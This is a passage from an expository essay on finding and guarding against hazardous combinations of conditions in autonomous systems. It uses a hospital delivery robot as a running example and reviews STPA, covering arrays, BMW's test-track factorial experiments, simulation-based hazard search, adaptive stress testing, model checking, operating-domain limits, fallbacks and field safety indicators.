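Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only in operation. They write that many evaluations have compared it with fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and failure-mode analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail and the effects of each failure. In all of these evaluations, STPA reportedly found every cause that the older methods did, and many more, at much lower cost.

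The handbook gives no figures for this claim and refers readers only to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. It deliberately omits most references because it is a practical guide. Readers therefore cannot tell from the handbook how experienced each team was, how long each worked or how finely each divided its findings.

The best evidence that Leveson and Thomas mention comes from blind tests, in which the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened and only STPA revealed its cause. Blind testing prevents hindsight from helping the analysts, but the value of the results still depends on how many accidents the organisers tried and whether they also reported the ones that STPA missed.

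Diemert and Weber note that several other researchers have judged STPA effective, especially for interactions between components. They explain that this is hard to prove because someone would have to follow a system through its life and compare the hazards that occurred with those the analysts predicted. Researchers usually compare the findings of two methods instead, which cannot reveal the causes that both missed.

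Methods other than STPA can also identify causes that involve no failure. Leong and colleagues used a checklist to find the same hydroplaning problem that appears in the handbook's braking example. Accordingly, Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have identified the causes in the AI study.

The claim that STPA works early in design has better support. Analysts can begin with one controller, one command and one thing to control, before engineers have chosen any parts, whereas fault trees need a fairly detailed design. Starting early matters because, according to a 1984 estimate that Leveson and Thomas cite, engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage.

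The claim about unknowns is plausible for factors that involve commands, feedback and beliefs. For example, analysts might not have listed the stored order in the corridor on their own, but STPA would direct them to it. STPA could not have identified the hospital gown, but its questions about beliefs could have led analysts to the gown's effect, which is that the robot mistakes an occupied corridor for a clear one.

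### Cost, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that people judge rare events badly and that past data can mislead when a system is new. They report that engineers on real projects dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA had produced plausible scenarios leading to them.

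That is a good reason not to discard a scenario early, but a team with 60 scenarios still has to decide which to address first. The team can rank them by the losses they lead to, since STPA records those links. To rank them by frequency, analysts need another method, such as a fault tree for the most serious scenarios.

Critics also object that STPA takes too much time, requires scarce expertise and depends on personal judgement. Mylius replies that a team can start with its most serious losses and reuse much of the work later. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects. Google says it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had found these defects earlier. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the estimate relies on hindsight.

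Mylius responds to the criticism of subjectivity by arguing that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce. This justifies qualitative analysis in general, but it does not show that two teams using STPA would agree. Diemert and Weber point out that analysts can draw different control structures for the same system, and the rest of the analysis depends on that diagram. If one hospital team includes the cleaners as controllers of the corridor and another leaves them out, only the first team is likely to consider when the cleaners wash the floor.

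## Searching combinations by computer

The hospital team has to recognise for itself that the cleaners belong in its analysis. Once the team has listed the factors, a computer can work through many more combinations than people could in meetings. Suppose the team describes the corridor using 20 factors, such as the floor, the lighting and the distance to the nearest person, and gives each factor four possible values. That makes 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer simulating a thousand of them a second would take about 35 years to try them all.

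There are far fewer combinations of two or three values. There are 190 ways to choose two of the factors, and each choice allows 16 pairs of values, which makes 3,040 pairs. The same calculation for three factors gives 72,960 triples. If two or three particular values are enough to cause a collision, the team can find that combination without a trillion runs.

### Packing pairs into a few tests

Each test sets all 20 factors at once, so it includes 190 pairs of values. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair, or every triple, at least once. For the robot's three everyday conditions, four tests cover all 12 pairs of values:

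| Test | Floor | Detection | Speed | Person 2.2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Normal | Normal | Robot stops in time |
| 2 | Dry | Slow | Higher | Robot hits them at 1.48 m/s |
| 3 | Wet | Normal | Higher | Robot hits them at 1.26 m/s |
| 4 | Wet | Slow | Normal | Robot hits them at 0.87 m/s |

Starting from an ordinary day and changing one condition at a time would also take four tests, but none would produce a collision. The covering array, however, omits the worst case, in which all three conditions hold and the robot hits the person at 1.76 m/s.

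With 20 factors of four values each, covering every pair of values from different factors takes at least 16 tests, because any two factors have 16 such pairs. A known construction needs 28. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and a simple program that adds one test at a time can always cover them in 712 or fewer. A simulator that runs a thousand tests a second would finish either set of tests in under a second.

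However, a covering array only guarantees that each pair appears in some test, whatever values the other 18 factors take. Suppose the team includes the person's distance as a factor. If the only test with a wet floor and slow detection puts the person 2.8 m away, the robot stops 10 cm short and passes the test. The collision at 2.2 m depends on three values, so the team needs an array that covers every triple to be sure of finding it. One factor can also hide the effect of others, as when a parked bed has already stopped the robot.

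### How many conditions a failure needs

Whether to cover pairs, triples or larger sets depends on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, using failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database system. A single condition was enough to cause 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the system. One or two conditions were enough for 70% to 97%, and no failure needed more than six.

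This is encouraging for software testers, but the reports include only failures that someone noticed and explained. A failure that needed nine conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to appear in the reports.

The pattern also may not hold for a robot's physical surroundings. A software bug often sits in a branch that runs only when a few specific conditions are true, whereas a safety margin can shrink a little at a time. Suppose six small changes each add 18 cm to the robot's stopping distance. Any five fit within its one-metre margin, but all six add 1.08 m and cause a collision. An array that covers every triple might not include a test with all six.

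Learned perception is even harder to test this way. The settings "wet floor, dim light" can produce many different camera images, and a model may detect a person in one and miss her in another. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that the robot will pass another with the same settings, so engineers have to repeat each test and measure how much the results vary.

### Measuring interactions on a test track

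*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW used repeated measurements together with a planned set of combinations. BMW applied the framework to its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system lets the driver look away from the road but may prompt them to take over.

The engineers first ask specialists which factors might affect a sensor, such as rain or the size of an object. They then plan which combinations to test, leaving out impossible ones, such as rain in a tunnel, and checking that the rest are safe for the test drivers. They test these combinations by driving on a test track with dummy targets, and record the raw sensor data. When the software changes, they can run the new version on the same recordings instead of repeating the drives. Finally, they use regression, a statistical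 method, to estimate how much each factor affects the sensor and decide which factors matter.

The paper illustrates this with a sensor that has to detect a vehicle partly blocking the lane. A team varies four factors, each with a low and a high setting: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. The team first measures the detection distance with all four factors low, and then raises one at a time. It tests each of these five combinations 20 times, for 100 runs, and concludes that only offset and speed matter. It then tests all 16 possible combinations six times each, for 96 runs, and finds that the angle matters too and that its effect depends on speed.

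The data are artificial, so readers can see exactly why the first design failed. Werling and colleagues generated each measurement from this formula:

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + random error

Here *y* is the detection distance in arbitrary units, *x*₁ is the offset, *x*₂ the angle and *x*₃ the speed. Each *x* is −1 at its low setting and +1 at its high setting. Rain has no effect.

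At low speed, the two terms containing the angle become −2*x*₂ + 2*x*₂ and cancel, so the angle has no effect. At high speed, they add up to −4*x*₂, so changing the angle from low to high shortens the detection distance by 8 units. The one-at-a-time design missed this effect because it changed the angle only at low speed. It also gave a misleading estimate of the effect of speed, because the team raised the speed only at the low angle, where doing so adds 10 units, and at the high angle it adds only 2.

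The second design was also more precise, with margins of error about a third narrower despite using four fewer runs. Each run provided information about every factor, so the team could compare 48 runs at each factor's high setting with 48 at its low setting, up from 20 and 20 in the first design.

Each additional factor with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so 20 such factors would give more than a million. Engineers then test a selected fraction and rely on the "sparsity of effects", the assumption that a few factors and simple interactions explain most of the results. This seems reasonable for typical detection distances but riskier for rare collisions, which may result from the complicated interactions that engineers assumed were negligible. Testing only two settings can also miss problems at intermediate settings, such as glare that is worst when the sun is at a medium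 height.

Werling and colleagues drop weak factors, except those that affect several redundant sensors, because these may cause the sensors to fail together. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car will fail to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. To support the same estimate by testing only the complete car, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

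This saving depends on the sensors missing pedestrians independently, but radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

Once the engineers have chosen the factors, they model how these depend on one another, using data from customers' cars where possible. They then simulate many randomly drawn scenarios to estimate the risk of injury. Werling and colleagues simplified their published examples, especially the numbers, to make the framework easier to follow, so the examples show how the method works but can't be used to judge how safe BMW's car is.

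### Deviations in a simulated military unit

In BMW's analysis, the factors affect a single car. When several machines and people work together, an accident may depend on how one of them responds to another's mistake. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) gives the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on which other units are nearby, what their procedures are, and whether people expect an enemy or think there is a ceasefire. In some situations, an accident could happen even if every unit behaved normally.

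In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) proposed a way to search for such accidents, intended to work without analysts knowing in advance which features of the system mattered for safety. They illustrated it with a military case study.

The analysts first build a multi-agent model, a simulation in which each aircraft, vehicle or unit has its own information and goals. They choose the missions to simulate and the accidents to look for. They also list deviations, such as a lost radio link, by applying five guidewords to six parts of a generic agent, which gives 30 prompts for each type of agent. The computer then runs the missions with different combinations of deviations and records any accidents.

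Thirty deviations, each present or absent, make more than a billion combinations. The analysts therefore assign a probability to each deviation, and the program skips any combination whose joint probability is below a threshold. The threshold, taken from the nuclear industry, is one in ten million per year of operation, or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

This rule focuses the search on plausible cases, but it can exclude some of them if analysts multiply the probabilities of deviations that share a cause. If two deviations each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in an hour-long mission, multiplying gives 10⁻¹², which is below the threshold, even if the two usually occur together.

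The runs produce far too much data for people to read, so a machine-learning program looks for rules that connect deviations to accidents. It builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the runs according to whether a particular deviation was present. One rule might be that if aircraft 1 loses radio contact, it collides with aircraft 2. To find out how a deviation leads to an accident, analysts use another program to trace the accident back through the log of a single run. For example, the program could trace an air strike back to a drone's decision to attack, and then to the report that gave the drone the target's location.

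Decision trees can miss hazards that arise from two harmless events when neither event changes the likelihood of the hazard on its own. For example, two hospital robots meeting head-on in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they block each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. If each robot chooses at random, half of the runs end in a blockage whichever side a given robot takes. A program that evaluates one split at a time would detect no effect from either robot's choice, although the two choices together determine the outcome.

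The York team tried the method on two case studies, one hypothetical and one provided by industry. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly report that it found "some interesting hazards", but do not say how many or compare them with the results of a manual analysis. They call the results promising and want someone to repeat the work on a real project.

They also consider the method useful if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it produces some false alarms, as long as those don't take too much work to investigate. This modest standard is sensible for a tool that suggests hazards for people to check, but meeting it would not show that a system is safe. The explanations also need checking, because a convincing trace may lead engineers to overlook other causes.

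*An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems* (Downes, 2013) proposes linking human analysis more closely with simulation. A HAZOP team would record its beliefs about causes and effects in a probabilistic model, then update them with results from randomised simulations. For example, a team that had recorded "no collision" as the outcome of late detection would have reason to reconsider if collisions kept occurring in simulated runs with wet floors.

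### Searching for the likeliest sequence

The York program selects which combinations to run using probabilities that analysts set beforehand. A search can instead use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Alexander and other York researchers later tested drones' collision-avoidance software with evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising test cases and varies them.

Adaptive stress testing applies the same idea to sequences of events. A search program chooses a disturbance at each moment of a simulation and tries to find the most probable sequence that ends in failure. The search is formulated as a decision problem with states, actions and rewards.

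In a simulation of the hospital robot, the state would include the positions and speeds of the robot and a nearby person. An action would be the next disturbance, such as a missed camera frame or a sudden step by the person. The program would receive a higher reward for more probable disturbances. If the run ended without a collision, it would receive a penalty that grew with the distance between the robot and the person. Near misses would therefore score better than uneventful runs, which would help the program improve before it had found any collisions.

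The rewards are usually based on logarithms of probabilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the collision with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Suppose ten missed frames in a row cause a collision on a dry floor, and five are enough on a wet floor. If the robot misses each frame with a probability of 10% and the floor is wet 5% of the time, the probabilities are:

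- dry floor, ten misses: 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000001
- wet floor, five misses: 0.05 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000005

The collision on the wet floor is about 5,000 times as likely, so the program should report that one.

But this ranking assumes that the misses are independent, and a person who is hard to see in one frame will probably be hard to see in the next. If the chance of another miss rises to 80% after the first, the probability of a collision becomes about 1.3% for the dry floor and 0.2% for the wet one. The dry-floor collision is now the more likely of the two, and both are much more likely than before. An engineer who followed the first ranking might spend months on wet floors even though the camera is the more urgent problem.

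*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft. The search found simulated near mid-air collisions in encounters with one or more other aircraft. It was better than random simulation both at finding these events and at finding likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier collisions than a tree search did and needed fewer calls to the simulator.

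These results support adaptive stress testing as a way to find failures, but finding the most likely failure doesn't measure the total risk. A thousand less likely sequences may together be more dangerous than the most likely one. Failure also needs to be defined carefully, because if any contact counts, the program may keep returning runs in which a person walks into a stationary robot, which engineers can do little about.

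### Checking a simple model first

Random and guided searches both examine a sample of the possible runs, but if engineers simplify the model enough, a computer can check every state the model can reach. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, check a simplified model this way and then simulate the results in detail. They use supervisory control theory, which engineers normally use to design a controller that keeps a system out of forbidden states. Huck and colleagues instead use it to generate the behaviours that lead to unsafe states.

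The stored order in the hospital corridor shows why two stages are useful. Suppose a simple model records whether the robot is moving, whether it has a stored order, whether the nurse is in the side bay, and whether the emergency bed is far away, close or already past. The model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. The computer would find the sequence in which the nurse leaves the bay, the software releases the robot, and the robot drives out in front of the bed.

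The simple model cannot show whether the bed would hit the robot, because "close" could mean 3 m or 10 m. If the robot takes two seconds to cross the bed's path and the bed is moving at 2 m/s, a bed less than 4 m away will reach the robot unless one of them slows down. Analysts can then use a detailed simulation to test different distances and speeds, but only for the sequence they already know is possible.

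The first stage is exhaustive only for the states in the model. If the analysts class a bed 8 m away as "far" and assume that far beds are harmless, they will miss the danger from one moving unusually fast. A coarse model can also produce false alarms, which the simulation can remove, but the simulation can't add a dangerous sequence that the first stage never generated.

Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combine similar techniques to study pilots and automation. The model checking is exhaustive, and the simulation represents how events unfold over time. They aim to find "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the pilots did not expect, while the design is still easy to change.

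Simulation can also test the assumptions behind an STPA. In *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, Ireland, Innes and colleagues (2023) look for accidents that could result from mistaken assumptions about where and how a system will operate. They express the STPA in logic that a computer can process, and use the driving simulator CARLA. They demonstrate the approach on a simple car door-locking system and describe it as a proof of concept, so it is too early to say how well it would work on a complete vehicle.

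In the hospital, an analyst might have assumed that the side bay is empty whenever the traffic program sends a robot there. If the analyst writes this assumption down, engineers can test it. They could simulate nurses, visitors and parked beds in the corridor and look for runs in which the assumption is false and someone gets hurt.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no accident, engineers know only that the factors they modelled did not combine to cause one in the simulations they ran. The search could still miss a real danger if the model leaves out a factor, the simulation differs from the real world, or there are too few runs.

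The number of runs is the easiest to assess. Suppose the hospital team chooses values for its 20 factors at random, with each factor's four values equally likely, and that a collision requires particular values of five factors. On average, one run in 1,024 will have all five, so about 3,100 runs give a 95% chance of including at least one. If the collision requires ten particular values, only about one run in a million will have them all, and 10,000 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

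If the team draws its runs at random using realistic frequencies, it can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the collision rate in the simulated hospital. With 10,000 runs and no collisions, the limit is about three in 10,000 runs. The team can't apply this rule to a guided search, because the search is designed to pick unusual runs. A guided search that finds no collisions may have covered the dangerous cases thoroughly, or it may have kept testing variations of the same near miss.

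The team can check the search by planting a known fault. For example, it could put the stored-order fault back into the robot's software and see whether the search finds the resulting collision within the usual number of runs. If it doesn't, then finding no hazards in the real software is only weak evidence that there are none. Planting faults that need two, three or more conditions to cause harm would show roughly how complicated a combination the search can find.

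The simulated world is harder to check. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly distinguish between finding every hazard in the model and having a model that contains every real hazard. They warn that a detailed simulation, especially one with attractive animation, could convince engineers that a system is safe because they have seen nothing go wrong. If the model leaves out the washing machine's spray, engineers won't discover the spray's effect however many times they run the simulation.

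## Protection against combinations that nobody listed

Even when a search for hazards finds nothing more, the hospital team's list is still incomplete. The team can't remove a combination it doesn't know about, but it can limit the harm that unknown combinations do. It can put some protections in place before the robot starts work. Others depend on noticing problems in service and changing the robot in time.

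### Margins, limits and barriers

The simplest protection is to drive more slowly. On a wet floor and with slow detection, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 2.7 m to stop. At 1.3 m/s it needs 2.17 m, so it can stop before reaching a person 2.2 m ahead. The team could choose this speed without knowing about the washing machine, by assuming only that something might halve the robot's braking while something else added half a second to its reaction time. The same margin would cover spilt powder and an overloaded processor.

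Events can still combine to exceed any margin. If worn wheels also cut the deceleration on a wet floor to 0.6 m/s², the slower robot needs 2.45 m to stop and hits the person. Each trip also takes about 15% longer at the lower speed. Because the robots speed up when deliveries run late, the team would have to cap the higher speed too. Otherwise, the longer trips would make speeding more common.

Narrowing the ODD by excluding one condition removes every combination that contains it, including those that nobody has examined. If the team has listed 30 everyday conditions, banning the robot from wet floors removes 29 of the 435 pairs (one in 15) and 406 of the 4,060 sets of three (one in ten). The restriction therefore removes a greater share of the larger combinations. However, the team can exclude only conditions that it can name and the robot can recognise. A ban on wet floors would not help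 if spray reached the camera while the robot was on a dry floor.

Some barriers work whatever caused the hazard. A bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact would work even if the software failed to recognise a patient in an unfamiliar gown. Gleirscher calls such mechanisms "protection", giving the airbag as an example, and distinguishes them from fail-safe responses, which react to a particular failure. These barriers tend to act late. The bumper, for instance, prevents injury only if the robot is moving slowly when it touches someone.

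Several protections are better than one if they fail independently. If two sensors each miss one person in 100, and a tenth of the first sensor's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss, both miss the same person about ten times as often as independent sensors would. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot that may fail to detect translucent walls, so its designers add a sensor of a different type. The guidance requires analysts to repeat the failure analysis after such a change, in case the change has introduced new hazards. Sensors of different types can also fail together, since spray could wet a laser scanner's window as easily as a camera lens.

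| Protection | Combinations it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wider margin | Losses of margin that add or multiply, up to the size allowed for | A further loss, or a robot that never brakes |
| Narrower ODD | Coincidences that include an excluded condition | Conditions that nobody named or that the robot fails to recognise |
| Barrier that works whatever the cause | Coincidences and chains, at their last step | Harm that occurs before the barrier acts |
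| Independent protections | Common causes that disable only one of them | Causes that disable them all |

### Leaving the intended domain

A narrower domain is little help if the system leaves it without noticing. Hawkins and colleagues devote a stage of the York guidance to operation outside the domain. In their examples, a car leaves its domain suddenly when it meets a flash flood, while a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow leaves gradually as the rain turns to sleet and then to snow.

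The system first has to recognise the boundary of its operating domain, which may itself depend on a combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can drive through fog only if visibility is at least 10 m, it is daytime and the speed is below 60 mph. This vehicle would leave its domain at nightfall even if the fog stayed the same.

Because sensors are noisy and slow, designers may set the working boundary inside the real one. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its limit. Designers can also measure a condition indirectly. A car might treat rain as too heavy once its wipers switch to their rapid setting, provided they switch before the rain reaches the true limit. Near the boundary, a system might switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so designers can make it stay "outside" for a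 minimum time.

The system then has to manage the transition. The guidance describes a ship that navigates by itself only where the channel is wide enough and otherwise hands control to its crew. If the channel's width varies, the ship may hand over control repeatedly. It could keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or give up control in a wide channel when the crew isn't ready.

Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can need around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from the automation. At 60 km/h, the car travels almost 600 m in that time. Handovers also tend to happen in difficult conditions and to involve people who have had little practice. Fog that stops the sensors working makes driving harder for the person too, so both protections can fail from a common cause.

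Finally, the system needs a minimum-risk strategy, which determines how it behaves outside the domain. Sometimes it can return to the domain, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises, but a car can't change the weather that put it outside its domain. Satellites that lose power or orientation can enter a "safe mode", in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point their antennas at Earth and wait for commands.

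According to the guidance, analysts should look for hazards outside the domain with methods such as HAZOP, STPA or FRAM, but they can analyse only the features of the outside environment that they can imagine. A strategy that depends on fewer assumptions is therefore more likely to work when an unlisted combination occurs. Slowing down gently, for example, requires fewer assumptions about the hospital corridor than driving to the nearest side bay, which has to be empty and within reach.

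### Fallbacks need their own hazard analysis

A fallback begins after something unusual has happened, and the same conditions can make the fallback dangerous. Cruise's pull-over, for example, was harmful because a person was under the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) analyses a more aggressive fallback, in which a car swerves or deliberately drifts around an obstacle.

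Arab and colleagues define a hazardous state as one that involves a potential source of harm and has a nonzero likelihood of leading to a loss. Almost every state of a moving car meets this definition, so a car that took evasive action in every hazardous state would do so almost constantly. They therefore set a threshold for the risk of loss, which is the likelihood that a hazardous state ends in a loss within a limited time. The car needs an evasive manoeuvre only if the risk exceeds the threshold and the loss would be irreversible, such as an injury or a death.

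They also accept that some hazardous states are unknown in advance, and say that engineers should add states to the set when the risk of harm rises. But the distinction between reversible and irreversible losses needs to be clearer. The paper's definitions give property damage as an example of an irreversible loss, while its list of losses counts damage to the vehicle as reversible. This inconsistency could determine whether a car swerves into another lane to avoid damage to the vehicle.

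Arab and colleagues apply STPA to a car's swerve around a truck that blocks the road at a T-junction. If the car doesn't swerve, it may hit the truck. If it swerves when nothing is there, it may lose control or another car may hit it from behind. If it swerves too late, it may enter oncoming traffic, and if it ends the swerve at the wrong moment, it may fail to clear the truck or end up in an unsafe lane.

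They then ran 1,165 simulations on a dry road with different speeds and times to collision. Steering avoided a collision in 81% of them, compared with 45% for emergency braking alone. The average impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero, fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

These results support steering as an option in that situation, but the percentages are shares of a grid of test conditions. They don't show how often drivers meet each condition, so they aren't shares of real accidents. The simulations also assume that the car's sensors detect the truck and the road correctly, which leaves out the danger of swerving for an obstacle that isn't there. Arab and colleagues did not vary oncoming traffic, although their STPA identifies it as a hazard.

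Road friction shows why the conditions that call for a fallback matter so much. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes from speed *v* can stop only if the time to collision, at its current speed, is at least:

*v*/(2*μg*)

Here *μ* is the friction of the road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, this is 0.7 seconds on a dry road with a friction of 1, but 4.7 seconds on ice with a friction of 0.15. Ice therefore makes it more likely that braking will fail and the car will need to swerve, but it also reduces the grip needed for swerving. With one second to collision and a friction below 0.3, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed Arab and colleagues tested.

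The width of the gap also matters. In eight tests that varied the width, dodging never reduced the loss when the gap was narrow, while braking did in half of those cases. Eight tests are too few for a reliable comparison, but they show that a fallback that does better on average can be the worse choice in a particular place.

### Monitoring while the system runs

A system can also look for combinations as they develop during operation. In Gleirscher's 2017 driving model, a safety controller runs alongside the controller that drives the car. The safety controller watches for events that activate causal factors, which can be technical failures, disturbances from the surroundings, misuse or near-accidents. It then chooses a mitigation that should move the car to a lower-risk state.

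The driving situation determines which factors the controller has to consider. In one of Gleirscher's simulated drives, the car is driving itself with five factors already active, including low fuel and bad weather. From there it could reach 1,323 risk states. When the car enters a traffic jam, the model includes only three factors and nine reachable states. A controller could easily plan its response to nine states, but it has to recognise that the car is in a traffic jam.

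This kind of monitoring gives some protection against unlisted causes if engineers define the factors by their effects. Gleirscher suggests defining a near-collision by distance, acceleration and direction, so the controller could detect one whatever led to it. The hospital robot could compare the braking it commands with the deceleration it measures. If it slowed at only 0.75 m/s², it could limit its speed, whether the cause was water, a new floor polish or worn wheels. The robot would have to brake at least once on the slippery surface before it could react.

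Gleirscher limits the safety controller's task to known and recognisable driving situations. The controller also can't respond to an event that its sensors don't detect. If the robot's camera fails to recognise a patient in the new gown and the safety controller relies on the same camera, the robot and the controller will both register an empty corridor. Gleirscher leaves probabilities out of the model, so the controller can't compare a likely danger with a remote one. The paper presents first steps towards a design, with simulated examples but no trial in a vehicle.

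### Learning from vehicles in service

The York guidance covers only work done before deployment, but ISO 21448 also has a clause on operation. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) that developers must define a field monitoring process before release. They may have to reconsider the risk if they discover a new hazard, functional insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption about the environment or traffic rules stops being true. Useful records include emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and events that led the vehicle into a minimal-risk condition.

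Monitoring should also test the numbers behind the decision to launch. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the accuracy of the residual-risk estimate among the things to check. For combinations, this means checking how often conditions occur together. If developers use exposure to a scenario to argue that the risk is low, ISO 21448 requires them to account for the dependence between the scenario and its triggering conditions. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to estimate such dependencies using data from customers' cars, but they say that how to derive and represent them is an open research question. Storage, data transmission and privacy constraints make the task harder.

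UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first issued in 2020, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which connect this monitoring to the safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough. Each SPI compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the safety case claim tied to that SPI is false. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe SPIs as a way to check whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected.

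*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as accidents, from leading indicators, which are meant to give warning before a serious loss. An unexpected fail-safe activation is a leading indicator. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Indicators can miss a combination if each one measures a single condition. The washing machine would not set off separate indicators for wet floors and slow detection, but one that counted coincidences across the hospital fleet would behave very differently:

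| | Expected coincidences per day | Chance of two or more in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions independent | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| With the washing machine | 5 | 96% |

An alarm set at two coincidences a day would almost certainly go off within two days of the washing machine's arrival. If the conditions were independent, the alarm would go off falsely about once in 19 months. The team wouldn't need to know about the spray, but it would have to think of counting how often wet floors and slow detection occur together.

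After an alarm, engineers look for the root cause. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that include lowering the vehicles' speed, keeping them out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Developers also update the system, the safety case and the indicators. In the hospital, analysts would add the washing machine to the fault tree as a common cause, test the robot in spray, and check whether any other machine produces spray. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe feeding new issues back into the earlier analysis as part of the ISO 21448 process. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the process in the newer ISO/TS 5083 also continues through a vehicle's service life, with monitoring, incident analysis and field updates.

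### Near misses and the time to respond

Ratiu and colleagues want indicators to cover every near miss at system level as well as every incident and loss. Near misses are useful because a dangerous combination often ends harmlessly several times before it injures someone. Whether developers find it in time depends on how often it causes injury and how often staff recognise a harmless occurrence as a warning. If these probabilities are *h* and *p*, and occurrences are independent, the chance of recognising the combination before anyone is hurt is:

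*p*(1 − *h*) / [*h* + *p*(1 − *h*)]

Suppose a combination causes an injury once in every 20 occurrences. If staff recognise 1% of the harmless occurrences, they have a 16% chance of finding the combination before it injures anyone. If they recognise 10%, the chance is 66%, and if they recognise half, it is 90%. But if half the occurrences cause injury and staff recognise 10% of the others, the chance falls from 66% to 9%. Near-miss reporting is therefore much better at finding combinations that usually end harmlessly than those that often cause harm.

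Developers then need time to respond. Suppose the fleet meets the combination once every ten days, one occurrence in 20 causes an injury, and a remedy takes 30 days. The chance that someone will be hurt during the wait is about 14%, rising to nearly 80% in a fleet ten times as large. Ratiu and colleagues therefore say that the time allowed for a response depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. A large fleet may have to slow down or stop as soon as the alarm goes off, before anyone knows the cause.

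Their paper also lists ways indicators could fail. The chosen indicators may not cover the real problem, engineers may not find the cause in time, and restricting operation may not be enough. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators themselves. One detects a loss that occurred without any lower-level indicator crossing its threshold, which would expose a gap in the monitoring, but only after the loss.

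There is little public evidence that these loops work on combined events. Werling and colleagues wrote in 2025 that BMW's motorway system was operating within expected norms on all monitored parameters. This is the company's own assessment, and it does not show that monitoring caught a dangerous combination. Stronger evidence would include the date of the first near miss, the combination behind it, the change that engineers made, and records showing that nobody was hurt between the near miss and the change. Developers would also have to show that the remedy worked, because remedies can fail, as the attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses did. If the tail of rare events is heavy, even a long list of successful repairs may leave most of the risk in place.

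### Who bears the cost of discovery

When developers learn about combinations from systems already in service, some combinations first appear around people who never agreed to help find them. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's occupants and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who design and build the car judge whether that risk is acceptable. They ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement.

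The standards don't guarantee that the public will see a developer's safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer. The standard doesn't require the developer to publish technical information from its safety case.

Werling and colleagues argue that even careful development can overlook hazardous scenarios, so developers need to detect discrepancies in the field and respond before harm results. Developers could add that waiting for a complete list of hazardous combinations would mean never launching, and that delay would result in more injuries if the system would prevent more than it caused.

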